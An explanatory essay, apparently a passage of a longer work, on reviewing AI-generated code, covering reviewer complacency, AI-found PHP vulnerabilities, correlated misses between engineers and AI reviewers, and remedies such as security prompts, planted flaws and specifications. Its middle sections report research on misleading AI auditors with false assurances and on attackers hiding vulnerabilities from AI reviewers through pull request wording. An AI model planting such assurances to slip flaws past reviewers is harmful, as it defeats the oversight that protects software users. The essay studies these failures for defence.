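Agarwal and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50 percent in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones by early 2026. The human-written rate stayed at about 14 percent. The comparison depends on how the developer who set the agent to work is counted, because that developer was the only person who examined the code in 40 percent of the agents' pull requests. Independent review was less common for agents' code than for people's if that developer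 counts as the author, but more common if the developer counts as a reviewer.

Overload can turn into complacency. The reviewer in the queue example cuts her time on each change from twelve minutes to six because she has to. She now lets through almost six flaws a week instead of two, but she seldom hears about them, so six minutes seems to work as well as twelve. When the queue shrinks, she may not go back to twelve. In the gauge experiment, people who had worked with the steady aid still did worse than the others after the experimenters switched the automation off, which suggests that such habits can persist after their cause is gone. The comparison is limited because the gauge watchers were never short of time the way a reviewer is.

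Complacency can also cause overload. If engineers approve generated changes in six minutes because they trust the model, their managers will see quick reviews and may plan for twice as many. An engineer who then wants to spend half an hour reviewing a login library has to justify the delay. The company in the 2× study tracked the number of merged pull requests, which included changes whether or not anyone had read the code.

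When a complacent author sends out an agent's code without reading it, the reviewer has to do the author's checking as well as her own, which can overload her. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49 percent of respondents said that authors who couldn't explain or justify a change had become more common, and 26 percent said they had become less common.

The right remedy depends on whether reviewers are overloaded or complacent. Suppose a company hires a second reviewer to share the 80 changes. If the first reviewer was overloaded, both can spend twelve minutes on each change, and they again find half of the flaws. If both are complacent and stop after six minutes, each finishes in four hours and moves on to other work, and they still find only 29 percent of the flaws.

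Suppose the company instead warns its one reviewer about the dangers of trusting AI. This might help if she is complacent and has time to spare. If she is overloaded, she has only eight of the sixteen hours she needs each week to spend twelve minutes on every change. She can follow the warning and let the queue grow by 40 changes a week, or ignore it and feel guilty. Neither a warning nor a second reviewer would help much if she has lost interest because authors no longer read her comments.

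A company could look for the cause of short reviews by checking how long reviewers spend in quiet weeks. If the queue halves over a holiday and they spend twice as long on changes of similar size and difficulty, they were probably short of time. If they spend no longer than before, the queue isn't the reason their reviews are short. In busy weeks, a reviewer who is only short of time should still spend longer on the login library than on a report script, so if both get the same few minutes, a shortage of time can't be the whole explanation.

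## Can AI review make up for what people miss?

An AI reviewer might help with both overload and complacency, because a program can read the fortieth change of the day as thoroughly as the first. It might also find flaws that a rested and careful engineer would miss. Whether it makes up for what engineers miss depends on which flaws it finds and on how carefully they still review code when they use it.

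### Decades-old flaws in PHP

PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, is a core component whose code people have been reading and attacking for decades. AI audits in 2026 still found serious flaws in it. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes one that the security company Calif found by pairing advanced models with human experts. It affected `unserialize`, a function that turns stored text back into a program's data. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, the code had been vulnerable since 2005 because it was missing two lines that should have set a lock. Like the engineer with the login library, everyone who read that code had no wrong line to notice. The flaw is hard to exploit from outside, though, because few websites contain the kind of code an attacker would need.

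Two far more dangerous flaws, together called PHP2Shell, led to emergency fixes in October 2026. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at Wiz, a security company, who described proving the flaws exploitable as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve".

One of the two involves a PHP request that uses up its memory. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that PHP then abandons its current work and jumps to its clean-up code. If PHP was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the leftover bytes as finished data, and an attacker who has arranged those bytes can take control. A reviewer could read the clean-up code carefully and find nothing wrong, because the danger depends on where in the program the memory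 runs out.

According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, Sagi Tzadik of Wiz had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress also affected Drupal, another program for running websites. Eight hours later the agent reported that the attempt had failed, but that it had found a problem in PHP along the way. Tzadik first assumed the model was wrong.

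A PHP core developer had already noticed signs of the memory problem, however, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a Japanese account of the episode. The developer was fixing issues found in 2024, when professional auditors reviewed the most critical parts of PHP by hand and with tests. PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues from that audit, 17 of them relevant to security. Nobody had shown how to attack the memory problem, and the possible repairs risked breaking existing programs, so the team dealt with clearer problems first and then couldn't agree on a repair. On 11 August 2026 Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and the repair became the top priority.

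So the developer had looked in the right place and recognised a problem, but had no proof that it mattered, and the AI-assisted researchers supplied that proof. In ordinary code review, such proof could be as useful as finding flaws, since a reviewer who can't justify her concern may lose the argument to a colleague who wants to release the code.

The proof can be hard to check. In July 2026, a model called GPT-5.6 Sol took four hours to turn a WordPress flaw into full control of the server. The researcher who described the attack for Searchlight Cyber (2026) needed "much, much longer" to understand it.

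### What the audits leave open

The PHP audits relied on people as well as AI. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* points out that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. About 15 people then worked on the common cause and its repair for several weeks. An AI reviewer on a pull request usually gets a diff and no expert to direct it. The audits therefore show what AI can find under good conditions, but they don't provide a detection rate for everyday review.

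They also did not find everything. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that two days after the fixes came out, the PHP project announced a related flaw in the fully patched versions. It also quotes Calif's Ryan Austin, who cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

Many reports of flaws are also wrong or redundant. @IT reports that PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities from July 2026 onwards while handling more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each of the 15 came from one report, about seven reports in eight added nothing, though some of the reports may have come from people working without AI. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator interviewed in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), likewise considers the PHP flaw real but many other AI findings false or irrelevant. False reports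 use up reviewers' attention, and an engineer who has rejected six in a row may not check the seventh carefully.

### Who approves a change?

Companies now divide work between people and AI differently. Google keeps a person at the end of the process. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, summarises a safety report that Google DeepMind published in October. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of pull requests that engineers delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, and about 88 percent of changes still needed human work.

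Those figures describe who does the work, not who approves it. A person still checks every change before release, but when a change is fully delegated, that person may be the first to read it.

In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Google's chief executive also says, in AI's favour, that rollbacks have fallen by a third. Developers use rollbacks to return to an earlier version after a problem, so the fall is an encouraging sign about ordinary bugs, but rollbacks, like reverts, are a poor measure of vulnerabilities.

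Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. The company counts the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their changes until their record improves. Gill would have an engineer who owns the area review changes to payments, authorisation rules or shared interfaces.

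The company that set out to double its output falls in between. AI came to review more of its pull requests than people did, and He et al. found that review bots wrote about half of the comments. Vinext went further than any of these, with almost no human review.

Most companies seem to be improvising how they review generated code. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, only 14 percent of respondents said their organisation had clear standards for this and applied them consistently. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48 percent chose the person who requested the change and 14 percent the person who approved it.

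### When do two checks multiply?

Suppose an engineer misses 30 percent of the flaws in the code she reviews, and an AI reviewer also misses 30 percent. If their misses are independent, they both miss 30 percent of 30 percent, which is 9 percent. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 30 percent still get through and the second check has achieved nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

*m* × *q*,

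where *m* is the share of flaws the AI misses and *q* is the share of those that the engineer misses too. Her overall miss rate equals *q* only if the misses are independent.

Two reviewers can miss the same flaws even when neither sees the other's work, because some flaws are hard for both to find. Suppose half the flaws are visible mistakes and half are missing checks. In both rows of this table, each reviewer misses 30 percent of all flaws.

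| | Visible mistakes missed (engineer / AI) | Missing checks missed (engineer / AI) | All flaws missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 10% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 13% |
| Opposite strengths | 10% / 50% | 50% / 10% | 5% |

A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore care less about the tool's overall score than about whether it finds what the company's engineers miss. The PHP audits are good evidence that AI sometimes does. Calif's experts and models found a two-line omission that people had overlooked for 21 years.

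But people wrote most of that old code. When a model generates code, any flaw in it is one the model failed to avoid, and a reviewer built on the same model might also fail to recognise it. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested this directly. The researchers asked five models to write programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks, then used a mathematical solver to find the programs that were provably vulnerable, meaning the solver could produce an input that triggered the fault. A typical vulnerable program reserves memory for *n* numbers by multiplying *n* by the size of each number. If *n* is large enough, the result is too large to store and wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves too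 little memory and then writes beyond it.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, or 21 percent. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o identified 12 of 18. Six conventional code-scanning tools did much worse, together flagging only two of 90 proven cases, both for a different reason.

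Self-review is therefore useful. A model can recognise a flaw in code it wrote when asked to check, much as many developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment found a vulnerability only after a warning.

The 79 percent figure probably makes the models look better than they are, though. Every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100 percent, and nobody measured false alarms. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool determined which programs counted. But the models are old by now, and current ones may do better.

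The test also can't show whether models are worse at finding flaws in their own code than in other models' code. To test that, each model would have to review the others' programs too. If GPT-4o recognised 17 of 18 flaws in Mistral's code but only 12 of 18 in its own, a company would have a strong reason to have a different model review GPT-4o's code. If it recognised two-thirds of the flaws in both, it would be a mediocre reviewer in general, with no particular weakness on its own code.

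### Notes that call the code safe

Even if the reviewer is a different model from the one that wrote the code, their misses aren't independent if the reviewer relies on the author's account of the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how much a false assurance can mislead an AI auditor. They ran 16,572 audits of C and C++ functions from real projects, using both the vulnerable and the repaired version of each function. For many of the functions, the model also received notes like those from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing check was present, and others that an existing check was missing.

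The model deepseek-chat detected 75 percent of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64 percent when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations, and they improved it in two, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

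In its answers, Deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately against the code, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from whether the model checks a claim rather than whether it can, which in the earlier terms means that a false assurance lowered *a* more than *k*. This looks much like a commission error by a person.

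Asking the model to be sceptical did not reliably improve detection. One such instruction raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent in the first set of functions, but in a new set the gain was only seven points and not statistically significant. It worked better to have the model check the claims in a separate step and then show it which ones the code contradicted. In a test that Liu and Gao planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54 to 66 percent. A second model's six-point gain was not statistically significant.

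All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, so the results may not hold for the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The functions were also isolated from the rest of their programs, and Liu and Gao invented the false notes themselves. The related findings they cite are mixed. In one, attackers hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers by carefully wording the pull request descriptions. In another, misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models.

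The login library came with this kind of false assurance. In one version of the story, the author model wrote in its description that a valid signature makes further checks unnecessary. An AI reviewer that accepts this will miss the same flaw as the engineer, for the same reason. The engineer would then see two sources agree, even though the reviewer had only repeated the author model's claim.

### What happens to the person beside the AI?

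So far the engineer has read the code as she would without an AI reviewer. In a controlled experiment, Tufano and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do this. Their 29 experts reviewed programs, some by hand and some starting from an automatically generated review. Those with the automated review tended to focus on the places it pointed to. They reported more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite the same pattern in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* and suggest that automated support can draw attention towards easier problems.

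Models have improved enormously since the experiment, so it is out of date as a measure of what AI comments can contribute. Its result about attention may hold up better. If an AI reviewer is usually right about where the problems are, it makes sense for an engineer to concentrate on those places, and she has even less reason to look elsewhere. The automated reviews also did not make the experts more confident in their own reviews, which is surprising if one expects AI review to create false confidence.

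The NHS mammogram readers give an idea of how much this could matter, since the median reader's miss rate on cancers that the tool missed rose from 29 to 61 percent. If the engineer's *q* rose by the same amount in code review, and the AI missed 30 percent of flaws, the share that got past both would rise from about 9 percent to 18 percent. The pair would still do better than the engineer alone, who would miss about 30 percent. But a company that multiplied the two separate miss rates would release twice as many flaws as it expected.

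Having a person verify the AI's warnings is a common precaution, but it doesn't reduce this number. In the LeadDev survey, 74 percent of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but it can't catch a flaw that the tool didn't flag. If the engineer checks only the warnings, *q* is 100 percent and the pair misses everything the AI misses. If she also wrongly dismisses one in ten correct warnings, the pair misses 37 percent, more than she would have missed by reading the code herself.

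Adding another person may not help either. Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The crews were as likely as the individuals to miss problems the aid didn't report, and as likely to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. If one person misses a problem 40 percent of the time, two independent people should both miss it only 16 percent of the time. The crews' results suggest that their members' misses overlapped heavily, perhaps because both relied on the same aid or each left the checking to the other.

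Code reviewers can avoid some of this overlap by working separately. But two engineers who both start with the same AI-written summary of a pull request have much in common with that crew.

### Protection or confidence?

An AI reviewer helps to the extent that it finds flaws the engineer would have missed without causing her to miss others. Both effects can vary with the kind of flaw. Suppose an engineer working alone overlooks half of all omitted checks, and her company's AI reviewer overlooks 80 percent. If she reads less widely because the AI is there, and so overlooks 70 percent of the omitted checks it doesn't catch, then 56 percent get past both. She would have done better alone on these flaws, but an overall defect count could hide this because the AI may still be improving her results on visible mistakes.

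A company could add an AI reviewer to the login library in two ways. In the first, it uses the model that wrote the library, gives it the description and the passing tests, and shows the engineer its verdict of "no issues found" before she starts her review. If the model again fails to notice the missing check, she has a reason to spend ten minutes on the review instead of twenty. The approval record will list both an AI review and a human one, so the company will be more confident in the library even though the checking was no better.

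In the second arrangement, the company gives a different model the token standard and the code, but not the author's description, and asks it to find the line that enforces each rule. The engineer reads the library before she sees the result. The model may still miss the flaw, but its task requires it to look for the check, and missing it would not affect what she notices. No experiment has compared these two arrangements on generated core components, so the size of the difference is unknown.

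AI review could also protect the login library indirectly, by handling the thirty routine changes in the engineer's queue well enough that she has hours to spend on the library. This requires somebody to know which changes are routine, but 68 percent of respondents in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need deeper scrutiny.

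## Which changes help people find more vulnerabilities?

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws is the remedy with the best evidence and one of the easiest. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 150 people, 71 percent of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users of a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program copied it into a log file, along with the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

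One group got no special instructions. The researchers told the other three that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability is. One of those three also got a checklist of 22 general questions, and another got a checklist of seven questions chosen to fit the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
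| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security issues, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security issues, with 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues say the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that is a ratio of odds. The instruction alone raised the average detection rate for the two flaws from 12 percent to 54 percent, which is still a very large effect for one request.

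In the earlier formula, *d* = *a* × *k*, the request must have raised *a*, the chance that a reviewer properly examines the right place, because it can't have taught anyone that MD5 is weak. Reviewers who didn't get the request often said they had been thinking about something else, such as the code's structure. Those who got it and still missed the MD5 flaw mostly blamed a lack of knowledge (low *k*).

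Other experiments also suggest that prompting people to consider security helps. Braz and colleagues cite one in which 40 students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions left out security stored them securely, but 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution made some attempt to do so. An experiment by Serafini and colleagues is closer to work with AI-generated code because it used manipulated ChatGPT answers. Bappy and colleagues report that security prompts and guidelines in that experiment made developers use less of the insecure code.

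A company that adds "consider security" to its pull request template shouldn't expect the full gain seen in the experiment. Participants reviewed one change and could infer from the request that there was something to find. Reviewers can't infer that from a line that appears on all forty of the week's changes. It would probably work better to reserve the request for core components and have one reviewer read them a second time for security alone. That reviewer would reread the login library, but not the report script.

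### Why didn't the checklists help?

The checklists produced no statistically significant gain, although both included questions that pointed towards the two flaws. The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. Three more people found the MD5 flaw with the tailored list than without it, and with 41 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28.

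Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. Others read the relevant question but answered it incorrectly, including one who judged MD5 to be a good choice. But some people went back to code they had passed over because of the list, and 32 of the 76 who received one found it helpful.

Both flaws were also visible in the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a list would have exposed the login library's missing check. A list should be most useful when the flaw is a missing line, because nothing in the code prompts the reviewer to think of it.

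Older research on checklists is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study of students in which a checklist helped them find more problems with half as many false alarms, and another in which it made no significant difference. They also cite an analysis of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report vulnerabilities. Outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers hadn't followed a well-known security checklist while writing the code. But companies that use checklists may be more careful in other ways.

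The wording of the questions may also matter. A reviewer can answer yes to "Does the code protect passwords properly?" after a glance, but she has to find the relevant code to answer "Which method protects the passwords, and on which line?" She may still wrongly believe that MD5 is safe for passwords, but a colleague who reads her answer can correct her.

### Does it help to see the machine fail?

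The remaining evidence about human attention comes mostly from people who weren't reviewing code, but it gives good reason to doubt that warnings are enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 40 students had an automated aid and 40 did not. The experimenters told the first group that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right. The aid announced 94 percent of events, though the students thought it announced only about 81 percent. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it left out, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

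Overall, these students did better than the students without the aid, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100 instead of 84. They relied on the aid even though they distrusted it more than it deserved. Telling engineers only how often models make mistakes may therefore change what they believe without changing how they review.

Experiencing a failure can have a stronger effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and used the results of 23. An automated aid announced and diagnosed faults, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half the students but failed to announce two of ten faults for the others. The experimenter then told the students how well they had detected faults.

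In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail during training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, apparently because the warned students had now seen it fail too.

However, when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. So experiencing one kind of failure made students check more for that kind, but not for the other. *Complacency and bias in human use of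 automation* concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. These results partly fit that conclusion, but the fall in omission errors suggests that it is too broad.

A practice exercise for code review would use flaws that the company's own reviewers once missed. An engineer would review perhaps six old AI-generated changes, then learn which had a missing check despite passing tests and a clean AI review. Some changes should also come with a false description, because practice on flaws that the AI review didn't flag may not protect her from bad advice. The exercise might take half a day per engineer, plus the time to prepare the examples.

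Limited evidence suggests that this could work with programmers. The volunteers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more hidden bugs after seeing their results halfway through, though practice may explain some of that. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. The spacecraft test took 100 minutes, but an engineer might review generated code for a year before the next serious flaw.

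### Should companies plant flaws?

Airports remind their staff of rare threats much more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that many countries require a system that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible signs of editing in one in six of the projected images, though these had only a small effect on detection.

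People tend to miss rare targets, and planting extra ones might counteract this by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 percent to 75.6 percent, without a significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but didn't examine significantly more shapes.

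This also limits the method. In another of the experiments, some students were shown planted examples of only one of the two letters, and they got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only SQL injection flaws might therefore make its reviewers better at finding those flaws but not other kinds.

Results elsewhere are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested young adults instead of radiologists, using simple images, some made to resemble tumours. They compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload equal. In the more realistic test, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, and readers didn't become convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial.

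They planted targets throughout because the benefit of short bursts of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and that only these bursts, combined with feedback, raised detection, though they also raised false alarms. Feedback may not be a reliable remedy either, since *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, found no support for it.

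In code review, a company could delete one check from a correct change and see whether the reviewer notices. A missing check would resemble the login library's flaw much more than an obviously bad line would. Reviewing the planted changes would also take time. If one change in six were planted, as in one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, a reviewer with 40 real changes a week would get eight more. At twelve minutes each, those would take 96 minutes of her eight hours.

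The worst risk is that a planted flaw gets released. The flaw should therefore exist only in a copy that nobody can merge, and the review tool should reveal it as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict. Reviewers may resent the trick or start treating a real flaw as another test. Colleagues may also blame the supposed author of a change before they learn that the flaw was planted.

Unlike reverts and comments, planted flaws can also measure the detection rate. But a small sample gives only a rough estimate for one person. If an engineer finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, her true rate could be from about 40 to 80 percent. Results for a whole team over several months would be more useful, and a fairer basis for decisions than a ranking of its members.

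### Deciding first, and answering for the decision

An AI's answer can influence a reviewer before she has formed her own view. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think first, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but the most effective ones were also the least popular. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so the reviewers who most need such a step might benefit least.

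For the login library, the review tool could hide the model's description and any AI review until the engineer has written down her own concerns. She would lose some time, because a good description can save her from having to work out the code's purpose. As a compromise, the tool could show her what the library is for but hide every claim that it is safe.

A company could also show the engineer more than one answer. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model after seeing several of its outputs, which could contradict each other. If a company had two models write the token code separately, and only one version checked whether the token matched its application, the engineer would have a reason to ask why they differed. This costs little, but it fails if both models leave out the same check.

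The evidence on accountability is harder to use. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, only the accountability that pilots felt of their own accord was associated with more checking. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same link in students. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, credits Skitka, Mosier and Burdick with showing in 2000 that accountability can improve performance, but it was unclear how well earlier findings carry over to work with automation.

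What people are held accountable for probably affects how many vulnerabilities they find. An engineer whose manager counts merged pull requests is accountable for speed. To make her accountable for accuracy, a company could have a colleague repeat a random one in twenty of her reviews without seeing her conclusions, then compare findings with her. If she reviews 80 changes a week, that adds four reviews, or 48 minutes at twelve minutes each. Such a check is closer to a real consequence than a box that says "I take responsibility", but the idea is extrapolated from flight simulators.

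### Checks that need less attention

All of these measures are meant to make developers more attentive. A company can also change the code's own checks so that less depends on their attention. None of the experiments above tested such changes, and the argument for them is based mainly on how the known flaws arose.

The most direct change is to test for forbidden behaviour. For each action the login library must refuse, somebody writes a test that attempts it, such as presenting a lunch-app token to payroll. If payroll accepts the token, the test fails and exposes the flaw, regardless of how alert the reviewer is. The test also runs after every later change, including when an agent rewrites the code. But somebody has to think of each forbidden action, and a model that left out the check may also leave out the test.

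Before releasing a copy of an established framework, a team could turn each of the original's published vulnerabilities into a test. For vinext, that would have meant studying how people had bypassed login checks in Next.js or received another user's page from a cache. This wouldn't have revealed rules that the Next.js developers had never written down, so the team should also ask someone who has run the original on a busy site.

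Small changes are probably easier to review, as the Cisco study suggested, and Newman and colleagues list breaking up pull requests among the established best practices. But splitting up a change can make a missing check harder to notice. If an agent delivers the login library as twenty pull requests, each can look complete because the missing check doesn't obviously belong to any of them, so somebody still has to review the finished library as a whole.

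The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed considered it most helpful for organisations to support review properly and for code authors and tools to do more of the work before review. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. The survey relied on developers' own reports and didn't measure how many flaws they found.

### What a proof leaves open

For a small critical part, such as the function that accepts or rejects a token, a team could go further and use a machine-checked proof. Somebody first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, not just the ones a test would try. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so the team doesn't need to trust the proof's author as long as that program is sound.

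Suppose the specification for the login library is that, for every token *t*,

accept(*t*) → signed(*t*) and unexpired(*t*).

The specification requires that any token the library accepts has a valid signature and hasn't expired. The flawed library meets this specification even when it accepts a lunch-app token at payroll, because that token has a valid signature and hasn't expired, so the proof succeeds despite the vulnerability.

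The specification needs another condition:

accept(*t*) → signed(*t*) and unexpired(*t*) and issued_for(*t*) = this application.

Now the proof can't succeed, because nothing in the code establishes the last part, and that failure would be a clear warning. But an engineer who forgot the check in the code could just as easily forget it in the specification, and a successful proof might then make everyone more confident in the flawed library.

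Even the longer specification is incomplete. A library that rejected every token would satisfy it, so the team must also state which tokens the library has to accept. The proof also depends on assumptions, such as that the server's clock is right and that nobody has stolen the signing key. The proof covers only the function, so another part of the program could still let a user in without calling it.

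A specification mainly helps reviewers by letting them concentrate on a few lines instead of hundreds of lines of code. This makes a missing condition easier to notice, but the reviewer still has to know what should be there.

### Ten hours for a login library

A team can use the same idea without a proof. Suppose an engineer has ten hours to review a generated login library of 2,000 lines. She could divide the time evenly, which gives her 18 seconds a line, or 200 lines an hour. That is slower than SmartBear's recommended maximum pace, and most managers would consider it a careful review.

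Suppose the library has three visible mistakes and three missing checks. If she finds 60 percent of the visible mistakes and 20 percent of the missing checks, roughly the rates in the experiment with the vacation program, she will find 2.4 of the six flaws on average.

Alternatively, she could spend the first two hours listing the rules the library must enforce, drawing on the token standard, past vulnerabilities in similar libraries and the teams that plan to use this one. If she lists 24 rules, she could spend 15 minutes checking each, six hours in all, and use the last two hours to read the riskiest of the remaining code.

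For each required check, she looks for the code that enforces it. If she finds it, she disables that code in a private copy and runs the tests. At least one test should now fail. If they all still pass, no test protects the check, and she writes one. If she can't find the code at all, she writes a test that attempts the forbidden action and sees whether the library allows it. Part of her list might look like this:

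| The library must | Code that enforces it | Test that fails without that code | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject expired tokens | Found | Found | Moves on |
| Reject a login code that someone has already used | Found | None | Writes a test |
| Refuse an unregistered redirect address before the user approves | Only at a later step | None | Reports a vulnerability |
| Reject tokens issued for another application | None | None | Reports a vulnerability |

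The third row is the check that Cloudflare's author had in mind but forgot to put in the code. To complete that row, he would have had to remember the rule and also point to the line of code that enforces it. The second row isn't a vulnerability yet, but without a test, an agent could later remove the check and people might not notice.

Suppose her list includes 80 percent of the missing checks and she finds 95 percent of those by tracing, or 76 percent of all the missing checks. She has less time to read everything else, so suppose she finds only 40 percent of the visible mistakes. On average, she finds about 3.5 of the six flaws, compared with 2.4 for the even reading.

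These rates are partly invented, and the result depends on them. With the same rates, the list is better when missing checks make up more than about a quarter of the flaws. If all six flaws were visible mistakes, the even reading would find 3.6 and the list only 2.4. A line-by-line reading may therefore work better for code that decodes images, where many flaws are arithmetic mistakes, while the list may work better for login code, which has many rules that somebody can leave out.

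The list needn't be perfect. With three flaws of each kind, it is the better plan if it includes more than about 42 percent of the missing checks. An authentication specialist could write a good list in two hours and leave some of the tracing to a colleague. Asking the model that wrote the library to draft the list from its own code would be risky, since the list could omit the same rules as the code.

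### Do people skim the extra steps too?

Any measure that adds a step may become less effective as people get used to it. An engineer who has filled in the same table for thirty libraries may copy the answers from the last one. Some evidence supports this, though most of it concerns steps that people bypassed at once rather than steps that gradually became less effective. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the software warned people about checklist questions they hadn't answered, but some still read the checklist too late for it to help.

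Forcing people to slow down doesn't solve the problem. Becker and colleagues review earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate misses. In another attempt, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, but they still didn't search more thoroughly. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on every pull request, or to scroll to the last line, may not make them read the code more carefully either.

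Completing a checklist might even make a reviewer stop looking too soon. Liu and Gao saw something like this in a small pilot with an AI reviewer. The model judged 10 of 30 pairs of functions correctly without a checklist but only five or six with one, because it then labeled more functions safe. People may not behave the same way, though completing other paperwork can also make them feel that they have finished.

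None of these experiments followed reviewers for months, so they can't show how quickly people start doing a useful step without thinking. It should help to use the longest procedure only for core components, and to ask reviewers for something that is hard to produce without checking the code. For example, a reviewer could submit a test that fails when a particular line is removed. Writing that test takes much more work than typing "Reviewed for security", and a colleague can run it.

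Changing the question can also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target every time. This stopped them from missing more targets when targets were rare. Similarly, a reviewer could name the three places where the login library is most likely to be vulnerable, even if she thinks it is sound, which should at least make her search. But the problem came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. The reviewer would face the same question when deciding whether her three suspicions were worth reporting.

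An engineer could also have a model fill in the whole table, which may save several hours and lose very little if she then runs the tests herself. But if she accepts the model's line numbers without opening the file, she is skimming the table just as she skimmed the code before.
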